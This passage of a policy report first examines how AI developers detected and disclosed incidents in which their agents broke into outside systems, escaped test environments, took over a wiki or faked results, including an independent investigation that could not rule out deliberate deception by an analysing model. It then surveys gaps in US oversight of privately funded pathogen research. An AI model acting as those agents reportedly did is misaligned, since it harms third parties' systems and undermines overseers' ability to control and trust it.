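The Medicare case was less serious. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

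Government emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, make this the easiest delay to divide up. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out by date:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | at least 29 |
| From the email to the public announcement | 14 |

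OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, five days after the agency was told. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported it on 24 September, the day the prime minister announced it.

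Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company had waited to learn more of the facts. He called the response "not good enough" and said that OpenAI would now notify people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to a later breach within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring, which raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. If his account is right, OpenAI sped up both detection and disclosure.

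OpenAI was slow to tell Services Australia about the breach, but no one else, including the agency itself, is known to have noticed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. A developer that never searched its old records would not have found the breach, so it would not have had to apologise for reporting it late.

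Government officials, like the company, wanted to control the news. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. On 18 September, when the portal was already offline, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything "without mutual agreement".

### Searching old records

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing tests it had already run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), or about one incident per 47,000 runs. This rate does not show how often such incidents would occur in ordinary use of Claude, because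 the runs were cybersecurity tests and the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, attributes the incidents to badly configured test environments.

According to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. If Hugging Face and Services Australia are included, at most two of the five organisations detected the intruder without help. In Anthropic's cases and the Medicare case, the developer already had the evidence, but nobody had read it.

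Another organisation's disclosure seems to have prompted the laboratories' reviews. Anthropic published its post nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, mentioned that announcement and encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's prompt statement therefore probably had benefits well beyond its own users, since it helped to expose breaches at organisations unconnected to the company.

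DSEwiki, a site for German software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on it. A group led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered the episode by rebuilding deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day after the group published its findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

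Fortune (2026) adds that the researchers saw signs that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. If the researchers were right, OpenAI detected and corrected the problem without disclosing it. Within days, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further cases.

The researchers did not need access to OpenAI, because a wiki keeps a public record of its edits. If the agents had written to a private database instead, outsiders could not have reconstructed their activity.

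### The UK institute's July tests

OpenAI says in a post on third-party tests that its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests companies' models. The institute reportedly ran the tests on 25–28 July and published an account on 4 or 5 August. If those dates are right, the public learned of the incident 7 to 11 days after it happened.

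That is far shorter than 97 days, but the two tasks were very different. The institute was monitoring a few days of tests meant to measure dangerous behaviour, a week after the Hugging Face attack had put people on alert. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of old runs. The institute also had no product to protect. It had some reason to be embarrassed about its test environment, but the model was OpenAI's.

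OpenAI's record is also uneven. It publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident one day after making the connection, but waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia what it knew. Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia was asking questions. Pressure from an alert victim may explain the difference in speed better than public or private ownership, but two cases are too few to be sure.

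### What METR could and could not examine

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and how they behave, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company agreed to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed.

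They worked with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, the company invited them back and supplied about 1,200, some of which they already had. They estimate that the final set captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

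OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues' access led them to conclude instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Knowing which explanation is right would help people design safer tests, and Hugging Face could not have worked it out from its own logs.

Other subjects were off limits:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
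- the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs.

Investigators cannot confirm when OpenAI knew what, and that timing matters most for judging its disclosure. The dates come largely from the company itself, although Hugging Face could dispute some of them.

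The researchers also report that they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had blocked even its own staff from using, and that they had to request data instead of searching for it themselves. There was too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and they cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them.

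OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Any inquiry that needs a company's invitation has this weakness, though investigators rarely admit it.

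### Official inquiries

US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September to object to reported restrictions on independent auditing of the incidents. He also said that the agents' campaign had been larger than the company had disclosed.

Australia's public inquiry has gone the furthest. A joint committee of its parliament questioned OpenAI on 6 October, when Kwon apologised, explained the delay and made his admission about the email. The committee seems not to have published its final report by late November.

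The government's separate "rapid review" has been much less open. On 10 November the prime minister accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time, but did not release the report or its findings, so outsiders can't check them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on an unofficial blog that tracks such cases, lists Services Australia among the bodies that carried out the review, which means the agency helped assess how the government had handled a breach of the agency's own portal.

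The federal police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report reposted by Head Topics.

### Counting the incidents

By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. These figures cannot be added together, because the first counts organisations and the second counts incidents. A single incident can affect a dozen organisations, or no outside organisation if the agent only fakes a result.

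The totals also depend on how thoroughly each company has searched. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025 and says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records. Anthropic told the Australian committee it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable Australian case. That is somewhat reassuring, but an outsider cannot tell how many breaches the search may have missed.

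As with the older corporate scandals, the known cases don't show how often incidents happen. If an agent gets into a system without the owner noticing, and the developer never reads the transcript, no one knows there is an incident to report. A developer that has announced no incidents may have safer agents than OpenAI, or it may not have searched its records.

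## Which privately funded biology escapes public oversight

Most of the US rules that require laboratories to report their work apply only to institutions that take federal money. The public depends on such rules because an experiment on a virus usually leaves no trace outside the laboratory unless something escapes. An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers, by contrast, leaves traces on machines its developer does not own.

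### Rules that come with a grant

The United States has no overarching federal law on biology laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Agencies instead attach safety rules to their grants and contracts. Under this funding-based oversight, a university that accepts the money must follow the rules or risk losing it.

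NIH has overseen genetic engineering in this way for nearly 50 years. NIH's guidelines on engineered DNA are a condition of funding, according to its *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). Institutions that NIH funds must set up a biosafety committee and report significant accidents to the agency within 30 days, or immediately if someone may have been exposed to a pathogen in a high-containment laboratory. Outsiders can request the accident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, NIH has also expected institutions to post their committees' minutes online since June 2025.

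The NIH guidelines apply to whole institutions, so a company that pays for genetic engineering at a university with NIH grants must normally follow them too. A company that does the same work in its own laboratory, without NIH support, may follow them voluntarily. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would extend the guidelines from engineered DNA to nearly all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause disease, but still only at institutions that NIH supports. Public comments closed on 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

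In *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*, an interview in the science magazine Undark, Gerald Epstein explained why the government has preferred to regulate research through grant conditions. Epstein is a biosecurity expert who worked in the White House science office from 2016 to 2018. Congress rarely has the technical knowledge to regulate a fast-moving field, and it must pass another law to fix a badly written one. Agencies can revise grant conditions far more easily, but they can also drop them easily. Universities had spent months preparing for a policy on dangerous pathogen research when President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect.

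### What binds every laboratory

The main exception to funding-based oversight is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. It controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and the coronavirus that causes SARS. A laboratory must register before it holds any of them, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Some experiments need the programme's approval, and its annual report gives how many it approved and how many it denied.

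The select agent rules come from laws that Congress passed in the 1990s and 2000s, and they apply equally to companies and universities. Unauthorised possession is a crime, so the police can investigate a suspicious laboratory before anyone is hurt. Epstein gives the example of a neighbour with a barrel of anthrax in the basement. Without the rules, the police would have to say that the neighbour was breaking no law.

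The federal select agent rules cover only the pathogens and toxins on a list, and a newly created virus may not be on it. HHS added certain laboratory-made combinations of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the list in November 2021, nearly two years after COVID-19 appeared. Workplace safety law, transport rules and export controls also apply to private laboratories, but the officials who enforce them don't generally ask whether an experiment is worth its risk.

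### The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy

On 20 July 2026 the government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Research on a biological agent, such as a virus, bacterium or toxin, is DGOF if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

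1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules);
2. weakening useful immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to treatments or preventive drugs, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
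6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as more patients than hospitals can handle, or a livestock disease that closes export markets. Without this second condition, the ban would cover much routine work. For example, flu vaccine manufacturers adapt viruses to grow well in hens' eggs, which arguably achieves the fifth outcome but is unlikely to cause a disaster.

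A project is "potential DGOF" research if it only might lead to one of the outcomes, with similarly serious consequences. It can receive federal money only after a new independent body reviews it and recommends it as falling outside the ban. The scientist applying for the grant first judges, in writing, whether the project belongs in either group. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists answered no. If funded research unexpectedly becomes DGOF, the scientist must stop it and notify the agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

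Earlier policies relied more on lists of pathogens and experiments. A list is easy to apply, but it misses unforeseen dangers. The new definition can cover an organism nobody has named yet, but scientists may disagree about whether an experiment meets it. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper published six weeks after the policy, urges agencies to adopt objective criteria for deciding.

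Experts also disagree about what benefits would be lost under a ban. Seven of the eight whom GAO interviewed believed that gain-of-function research of concern, GAO's similar but not identical category, had improved knowledge of pathogens. The eight split evenly over whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. One of the eight believed beyond a reasonable doubt that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several plausible explanations.

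### What the policy asks of privately funded research

A federal policy has stopped government funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. Officials plan to explore rules for private funding separately. The headline *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, therefore overstates the policy's effect.

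| Type of DGOF research | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | Bans the funding |
| Privately funded, at an institution that takes federal life sciences money | Requires the institution to identify the work and report it once a year |
| Privately funded, at an institution that takes no federal money | "Strongly encourages" equivalent oversight |
| Purely computational | Allows it, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern |

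The second row includes many companies. The U.S. Government policy defines a research institution as any legal entity that does life sciences research, so a drug company with one federal grant has to examine all its biology research, including projects it funds with its own money. But the wording appears to treat each legal entity separately, so a company might avoid this duty by moving a project to a subsidiary that takes no federal money.

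Institutions report to the federal agency that gives them most of their life sciences funding. The agency treats the information as proprietary where appropriate and includes it in a report to White House officials. The policy does not require anyone to publish this information. The independent review body must issue a public report each year, but it covers only the body's recommendations about projects seeking federal funds. If the system works, the government will detect more privately funded research of this kind, though little of what it learns will be made public.

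The information may also arrive late. If a university reports every January and a company-funded project starts in February, the agency might not learn of it for eleven months, and the altered virus could exist by then. Even then, officials would have limited power to intervene. The policy requires institutions to have procedures for "identifying and addressing" DGOF research whoever pays for it, but only encourages them to have plans for stopping work that is not federally funded.

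A university could fail to report, as DuPont failed to tell the EPA about C8. The policy addresses this risk partly through the False Claims Act, which lets people who know of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. New grants and contracts should state that compliance with the policy matters to the government's decision to pay. A lab technician who knew a university had hidden a company's project might then have a financial reason to come forward, though no one has yet tested this in court.

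The policy also includes a warning that institutions without federal money may affect their eligibility for future funding and contracts if they ignore its advice. This should influence a vaccine company that hopes to sell to the national stockpile, but it gives no such reason for caution to a company with only private investors and customers.

Under the president's May 2025 order, NIH suspended funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work, and those projects were still on hold when it announced the new policy. A company with no federal funding could have continued the same experiments throughout, as long as it followed the select agent rules.

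### Designs that exist only on a computer

The computational exemption also covers federally funded research. Researchers may develop software that designs new biological agents and use it to design them. If a federally funded team then proposes to make or modify an agent based on such a design, the policy applies.

There are sensible reasons for this. A computer file cannot leak from a laboratory and infect anyone. Software that predicts how a virus might change can help vaccine designers prepare for it. A rule strict enough to stop harmful designs could also easily restrict much ordinary protein research.

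But someone can send a file to a laboratory that has no obligation to the US government. The policy lists information hazards among the consequences that can make research dangerous, but the exemption leaves that risk uncovered. It also exempts companies that build AI tools for biology, unless they make the organisms as well. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

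### Two deadlines for the same guidance

The policy sets two deadlines for "implementation guidance". Its opening section gives departments 180 days to produce guidance suited to their own work, and a later section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. These may be separate documents, but the policy does not explain the difference. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that announced the policy to grant holders, mentions only the 120-day deadline, which is probably why that deadline is better known.

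| Days from 20 July 2026 | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 October 2026 | The independent review body |
| 120 | 17 November 2026 | Agencies' guidance to institutions, and a list of foreign entities of concern |
| 180 | 16 January 2027 | Departments' own guidance, new terms for grants and contracts, and a review committee at each institution |

The guidance seems to have missed its November deadline. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of new rules for its researchers, still advised them to watch for it. But the government did not release the policy until 28 July, and an agency that counted from then would have had until 25 November.

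Any delay mostly hurts federally funded scientists, because the suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. Universities must also set up their committees by mid-January, and each week of delay leaves them less time to learn what those committees should do. Late guidance does not affect companies that receive no federal money.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 virologists at the University of Alberta in Canada published a paper in *PLOS ONE* describing how they had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seems to have died out in nature, from DNA they had ordered commercially. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The researchers replied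 that scientists already knew this was possible.

American funding rules did not apply to a Canadian laboratory using a company's money. Even if the work had taken place in the United States, the select agent list would not have helped much, because it includes smallpox but not horsepox.

The seventh outcome in the 2026 policy closely describes this experiment, although reviewers would still have to decide whether it could cause serious harm. If they decided it could, the US government could not fund it. A federally funded American university could still do the experiment for a company and report it afterwards. If the company took no federal money, it could do the experiment in its own laboratory without telling anyone.

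The privately funded horsepox experiment is reassuring in one respect, because the scientists chose to disclose it. The lead researcher, David Evans, told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and the team then published it. A company that wanted to keep its vaccine method secret might not have told the committee or the public.

### Boston University's coronavirus

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a preprint about a virus that combined parts of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant. They wanted to know why Omicron caused milder disease. In the mice they used, the combined virus was deadlier than Omicron but less deadly than the original. Some newspapers reported only that it was deadlier than Omicron, and the public was alarmed.

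The NIH institute that funds research on infectious diseases objected that the university had not consulted it about the experiments. The university answered that it did not need to, because it had paid for the experiments itself and NIH grants had supported only tools and facilities the team used. The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had both approved the work.

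The two sides therefore disagreed about who had paid for the work as well as how dangerous the virus was. It is hard to determine who paid for work in a modern laboratory, because one experiment may depend on a federally funded freezer, a student on a charity's fellowship and chemicals bought with university money. A rule based on the source of funds gives everyone a reason to argue about funding when they should be discussing the danger of the virus.

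The 2026 policy settles part of this dispute by requiring any university that takes federal life sciences money to assess all its biology research, whoever funds it, and report any potential DGOF research. But the ban and the independent review still depend on federal funding, so a university could again dispute whether a particular experiment needs advance approval.

Boston requires certain laboratories to get the city's permission whether or not they have federal grants, and nearby Cambridge has regulated genetic engineering, including by companies, since the late 1970s. The area still has one of the world's largest concentrations of biotechnology companies, which shows that an authority can regulate private biology without driving companies away. However, these rules apply only within each city, and most American cities have nothing similar.

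### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, she found an unlicensed laboratory with refrigerators, hundreds of mice, and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. The company that ran it, Prestige Biotech, had links to a business that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests.

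Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps to run the select agent programme, visited in May 2023 and reported no evidence of select agents, but they did not test the samples. A House of Representatives committee later criticised the CDC for not testing them and for responding slowly when local officials asked for help. The city and county destroyed the material under a court order, so nobody can now find out everything that was there.

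Federal prosecutors first charged the man who ran the business with selling misbranded tests and lying to the FDA, not with keeping pathogens. Many dangerous microbes are not select agents, and a private business generally needs no federal licence to hold them.

Reedley is weak evidence about private research, because the business apparently made and sold tests and nobody has shown that it tried to alter a pathogen. It is better evidence about detection, because the federal government had no list on which the laboratory should have appeared, and an officer enforcing building rules found it by chance. If the owners had hidden the hose, the laboratory might have stayed in business much longer. The 2026 policy would have done little to help, because it relies on strong encouragement, and people who ignore licensing rules are unlikely to respond to that.

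### How much private work there is

Nobody has counted the privately funded biology projects that escape public oversight. Epstein told Undark that he isn't sure whether companies do the kind of research that needs special federal review, and that if they do, it is largely unregulated. GAO has recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded research on pathogens with pandemic potential. As of December 2025, the government had not acted on this recommendation.

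Companies probably rarely set out to make a pathogen more dangerous, since the result would be hard to sell and an escape could bankrupt them. But ordinary drug development can come close to the definition. In January 2023 Pfizer said that, while developing its COVID-19 treatment, it had tested in a high-containment laboratory whether the virus could become resistant to the drug, and that regulators require such studies of all antivirals. The third of the seven outcomes includes resistance to treatment. Whether Pfizer's studies would count depends on how dangerous a resistant virus would be. Officials may well conclude that they would not, since the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medicines and another part of the government requires the studies.

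Estimates of private DGOF research will therefore vary with how people read the definition. Under a narrow reading there may be almost none, while a broad reading could include work at many companies that develop antivirals or vaccines. The annual reports should eventually give officials a first count, but it will omit companies that take no federal money, which the government knows least about.

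### How well oversight works where it applies

Bringing private laboratories under the federal system would make people safer only if the system works, and its record is mixed. In June 2014, the CDC announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because colleagues had wrongly believed the samples were dead. In July, scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent deadly H5N1 bird flu to another government laboratory, and that staff took weeks to tell the agency's leaders.

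Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but all three pathogens were select agents, and the country's strictest rules did not prevent these failures at the agencies that knew most about them. The CDC published its own account within weeks, whereas outsiders needed a lawsuit to see DuPont's files. That autumn the government paused funding for some research on flu, SARS and a related coronavirus, and in 2017 it introduced a review for proposed research that might create or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential.

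Epstein helped to design that review and expected it to consider more projects than it did. It considered four between 2017 and 2024. HHS accepted three after changes and did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, reviewers recommended changes to reduce the risk and increase the benefit, but they found no safer way to answer the scientists' question. Some researchers who have been through the process complain that it is slow and opaque.

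Four seems low compared with a survey Epstein cited, in which 10% to 20% of biosafety officers reported that their institutions did research that would need this review. Even if the survey covered only 50 institutions, five to ten would be doing such research. Epstein offered two explanations but did not know which was right. The officers may have misunderstood a narrow definition and counted work that did not qualify. Or scientists may be doing research that needs review without realising it, which would be much more worrying.

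Some of the gap could also come from research that HHS does not fund. The special review covers only projects that HHS is considering for funding, so HHS officials would not see similar work supported by another department, a charity or a company, even if the university's biosafety officer knew about it.

HHS has information that would help outsiders judge, but it does not publish all of it. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins on the government's dual-use list. Most such work would not need the special review, because it studies dangerous pathogens without enhancing them. In December 2024 HHS agencies also gave the White House a report on their dual-use projects, including the risks reviewers had identified and the steps taken to reduce them, but they did not give the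 public the same information.

GAO found that the agencies' procedures were generally consistent with federal biosafety guidance. But the auditors worked mainly from documents and interviews, so their report cannot show whether reviewers made the right decision about any particular virus. Outsiders would need the results of the reviews to begin judging those decisions.

CDC officials told GAO that security risks and proprietary information should limit what agencies publish. But publishing totals is much less dangerous, and officials from the CDC and another HHS agency supported publishing the number of projects turned down because of risk. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to.

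GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of projects it supports. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would ensure transparency once a new policy was in place.

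## Proposals for overseeing privately funded biology

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and also addressed research that the government does not fund. Section 5 gave the White House science office 180 days to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" that research (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). The strategy had to include screening of synthetic DNA orders in settings without federal funds (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). If officials lacked the legal authority for any of this, they had to send the president a proposal for legislation by the same deadline.

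The 180 days ended on 1 November 2025. More than a year later, the government seems to have published neither the strategy nor the proposal. Under the July 2026 policy, a working group "will" explore options for privately funded research, so a strategy was probably not yet in force. In a newsletter of 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the group's work as still to come, but it was summarising the July policy and may not have looked for anything newer. The order required officials to send the proposal only to the president, so it could exist without having been made public.

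Advisers, senators, foreign governments and a former White House official have also proposed ways to close the gap in oversight. The proposals differ mainly in what would draw attention to a project: the expected result of an experiment, a grant application, possession of a pathogen, an order for DNA, or a request for insurance.

### Federal review whoever pays

In 2023, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that federal review of the riskiest pathogen experiments apply regardless of who funds them. If researchers could reasonably expect an experiment to make a pathogen contagious or harmful enough to threaten public health, federal reviewers would weigh its risks and benefits before it began. The board also recommended ending blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance.

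An advisory board cannot create penalties, and the usual penalty, withdrawing a grant, does not affect a company that has no grant. The government's 2024 policy, which never took effect, adopted much of the board's thinking about which experiments should be reviewed but again tied the review requirement to federal funding.

Private projects would also need a different review procedure. A scientist who wants a federal grant describes the experiment in the application, so officials see it before it starts. A company that funds its own research doesn't file such an application, so Congress would have to require companies to submit their plans, choose an agency to receive them and let inspectors check whether companies had withheld any.

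Many virologists disliked the board's wider definition because they feared it would send routine work on vaccines and common viruses into a slow review. The health department's reviewers have handled so few projects that it is hard to tell from their record how they would cope with hundreds.

### An independent board

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), backed by Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, would bar federal agencies from funding high-risk research without majority approval from a new Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would have nine presidential appointees, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. It would normally have 120 days to decide, and it would also set the minimum safety and security measures for the laboratory.

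The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports the bill because the body it would create would be free of agency bias and private financial interests. The concern about agency bias is reasonable, since NIH both funds pathogen research and helps judge its risks. The review body in the July 2026 policy partly addresses this concern, but it only makes recommendations, and a later president could abolish it without Congress's approval.

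The bill would have little effect on private research. Applicants for federal life sciences funding would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their proposed research is high-risk and whether they are doing active research with a select agent. Those who answered yes to either question would have to disclose who funds all of their active research. A university with an Ebola laboratory might therefore have to reveal that a company was funding some of its projects. The board could ask for more details but could block only federal money. If an applicant knowingly lied, the agency would start proceedings to bar it from federal funding.

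A company that never applies would have nothing to disclose. This limit is typical of the bills before Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists three bills, including this one, that would ban such research or subject it to independent review, and describes all three as dealing with federally funded work.

The Senate's homeland security committee advanced the Paul-Peters bill on 30 July 2025, according to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025), and formally reported it without changes in September. Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) showed no further action by June 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

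Even for federal research, the board would add up to four months to a process that some scientists already find slow. It would also have to judge a very wide range of work. The bill lists 13 kinds of dual-use research, and its list of high-consequence pathogens includes nearly all influenza A viruses apart from seasonal flu.

### A licence to hold pathogens

Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity expert who helped design the federal review, thinks that only legislation can govern research outside the federal system. His main reason is that police can investigate only a suspected crime, and a private laboratory that makes a pandemic virus more dangerous may not be committing one. "Right now, there's no law they are breaking," he told Undark. He would want such a law even if no drug company ever planned such an experiment.

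Cases like Reedley support the proposal for licensing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* observes that unlicensed American laboratories have operated until someone discovered them by accident. Under a licensing law, operating without a licence would itself be an offence, so an inspector would not have to prove that the laboratory held a dangerous pathogen such as anthrax.

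Canada has had a law of this kind in full force since December 2015. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, anyone who grows, stores, imports or experiments on a pathogen that can cause human disease generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, regardless of who funds the work. The requirement covers moderately dangerous microbes such as salmonella as well as Ebola, and also unlisted pathogens that pose a similar risk. Applicants who plan to do research must explain how they will manage its hazards. Licence holders must report accidental releases and laboratory infections, and people who work with the most sensitive pathogens need a security clearance. The agency can inspect laboratories and suspend licences. Courts can impose fines and prison sentences, with the heaviest penalties for deliberate release.

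The agency also publishes yearly counts of laboratory accidents that exposed people to pathogens. Canadians can use these to see how often such accidents happen in public and private laboratories, but not what any one company is doing.

But a licence mainly establishes that a laboratory can handle a pathogen safely, not that a particular experiment is wise. Canada's law was in force when the Alberta team recreated horsepox with a company's money. The team contacted the authorities, but a World Health Organization committee later suggested that officials may not have fully appreciated the significance of what the team told them. A licensing officer who checks the air filters and the staff's training could easily overlook the implications of the method.

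Epstein warns that only a new law can fix a badly written one, and he doubts that Congress can be relied on to pass it. His warning also applies to his own remedy. The select agent rules may offer a way around this problem, because Congress left the list of pathogens to the agencies, which can add to it without new legislation. The Paul-Peters bill is more rigid. It would adopt the select agent list as it stands on the day the bill becomes law, and the new board would have to vote on each later addition.

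### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories order long stretches of DNA from a supplier rather than making them, and they send the sequence they want as a text file. Before shipping the DNA, the supplier can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, it can ask questions or refuse the order.

Companies began to address the hazards of synthetic DNA before any regulation required them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, which alerted the industry to the danger. By the mid-2000s private organisations had developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use. Many large suppliers still screen voluntarily, but a malicious buyer needs to find only one supplier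 that doesn't.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that approved software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

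The policy still leaves out private buyers. It only "encourages" screening of all orders and has no means of enforcing this. A supplier that serves both universities and companies may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

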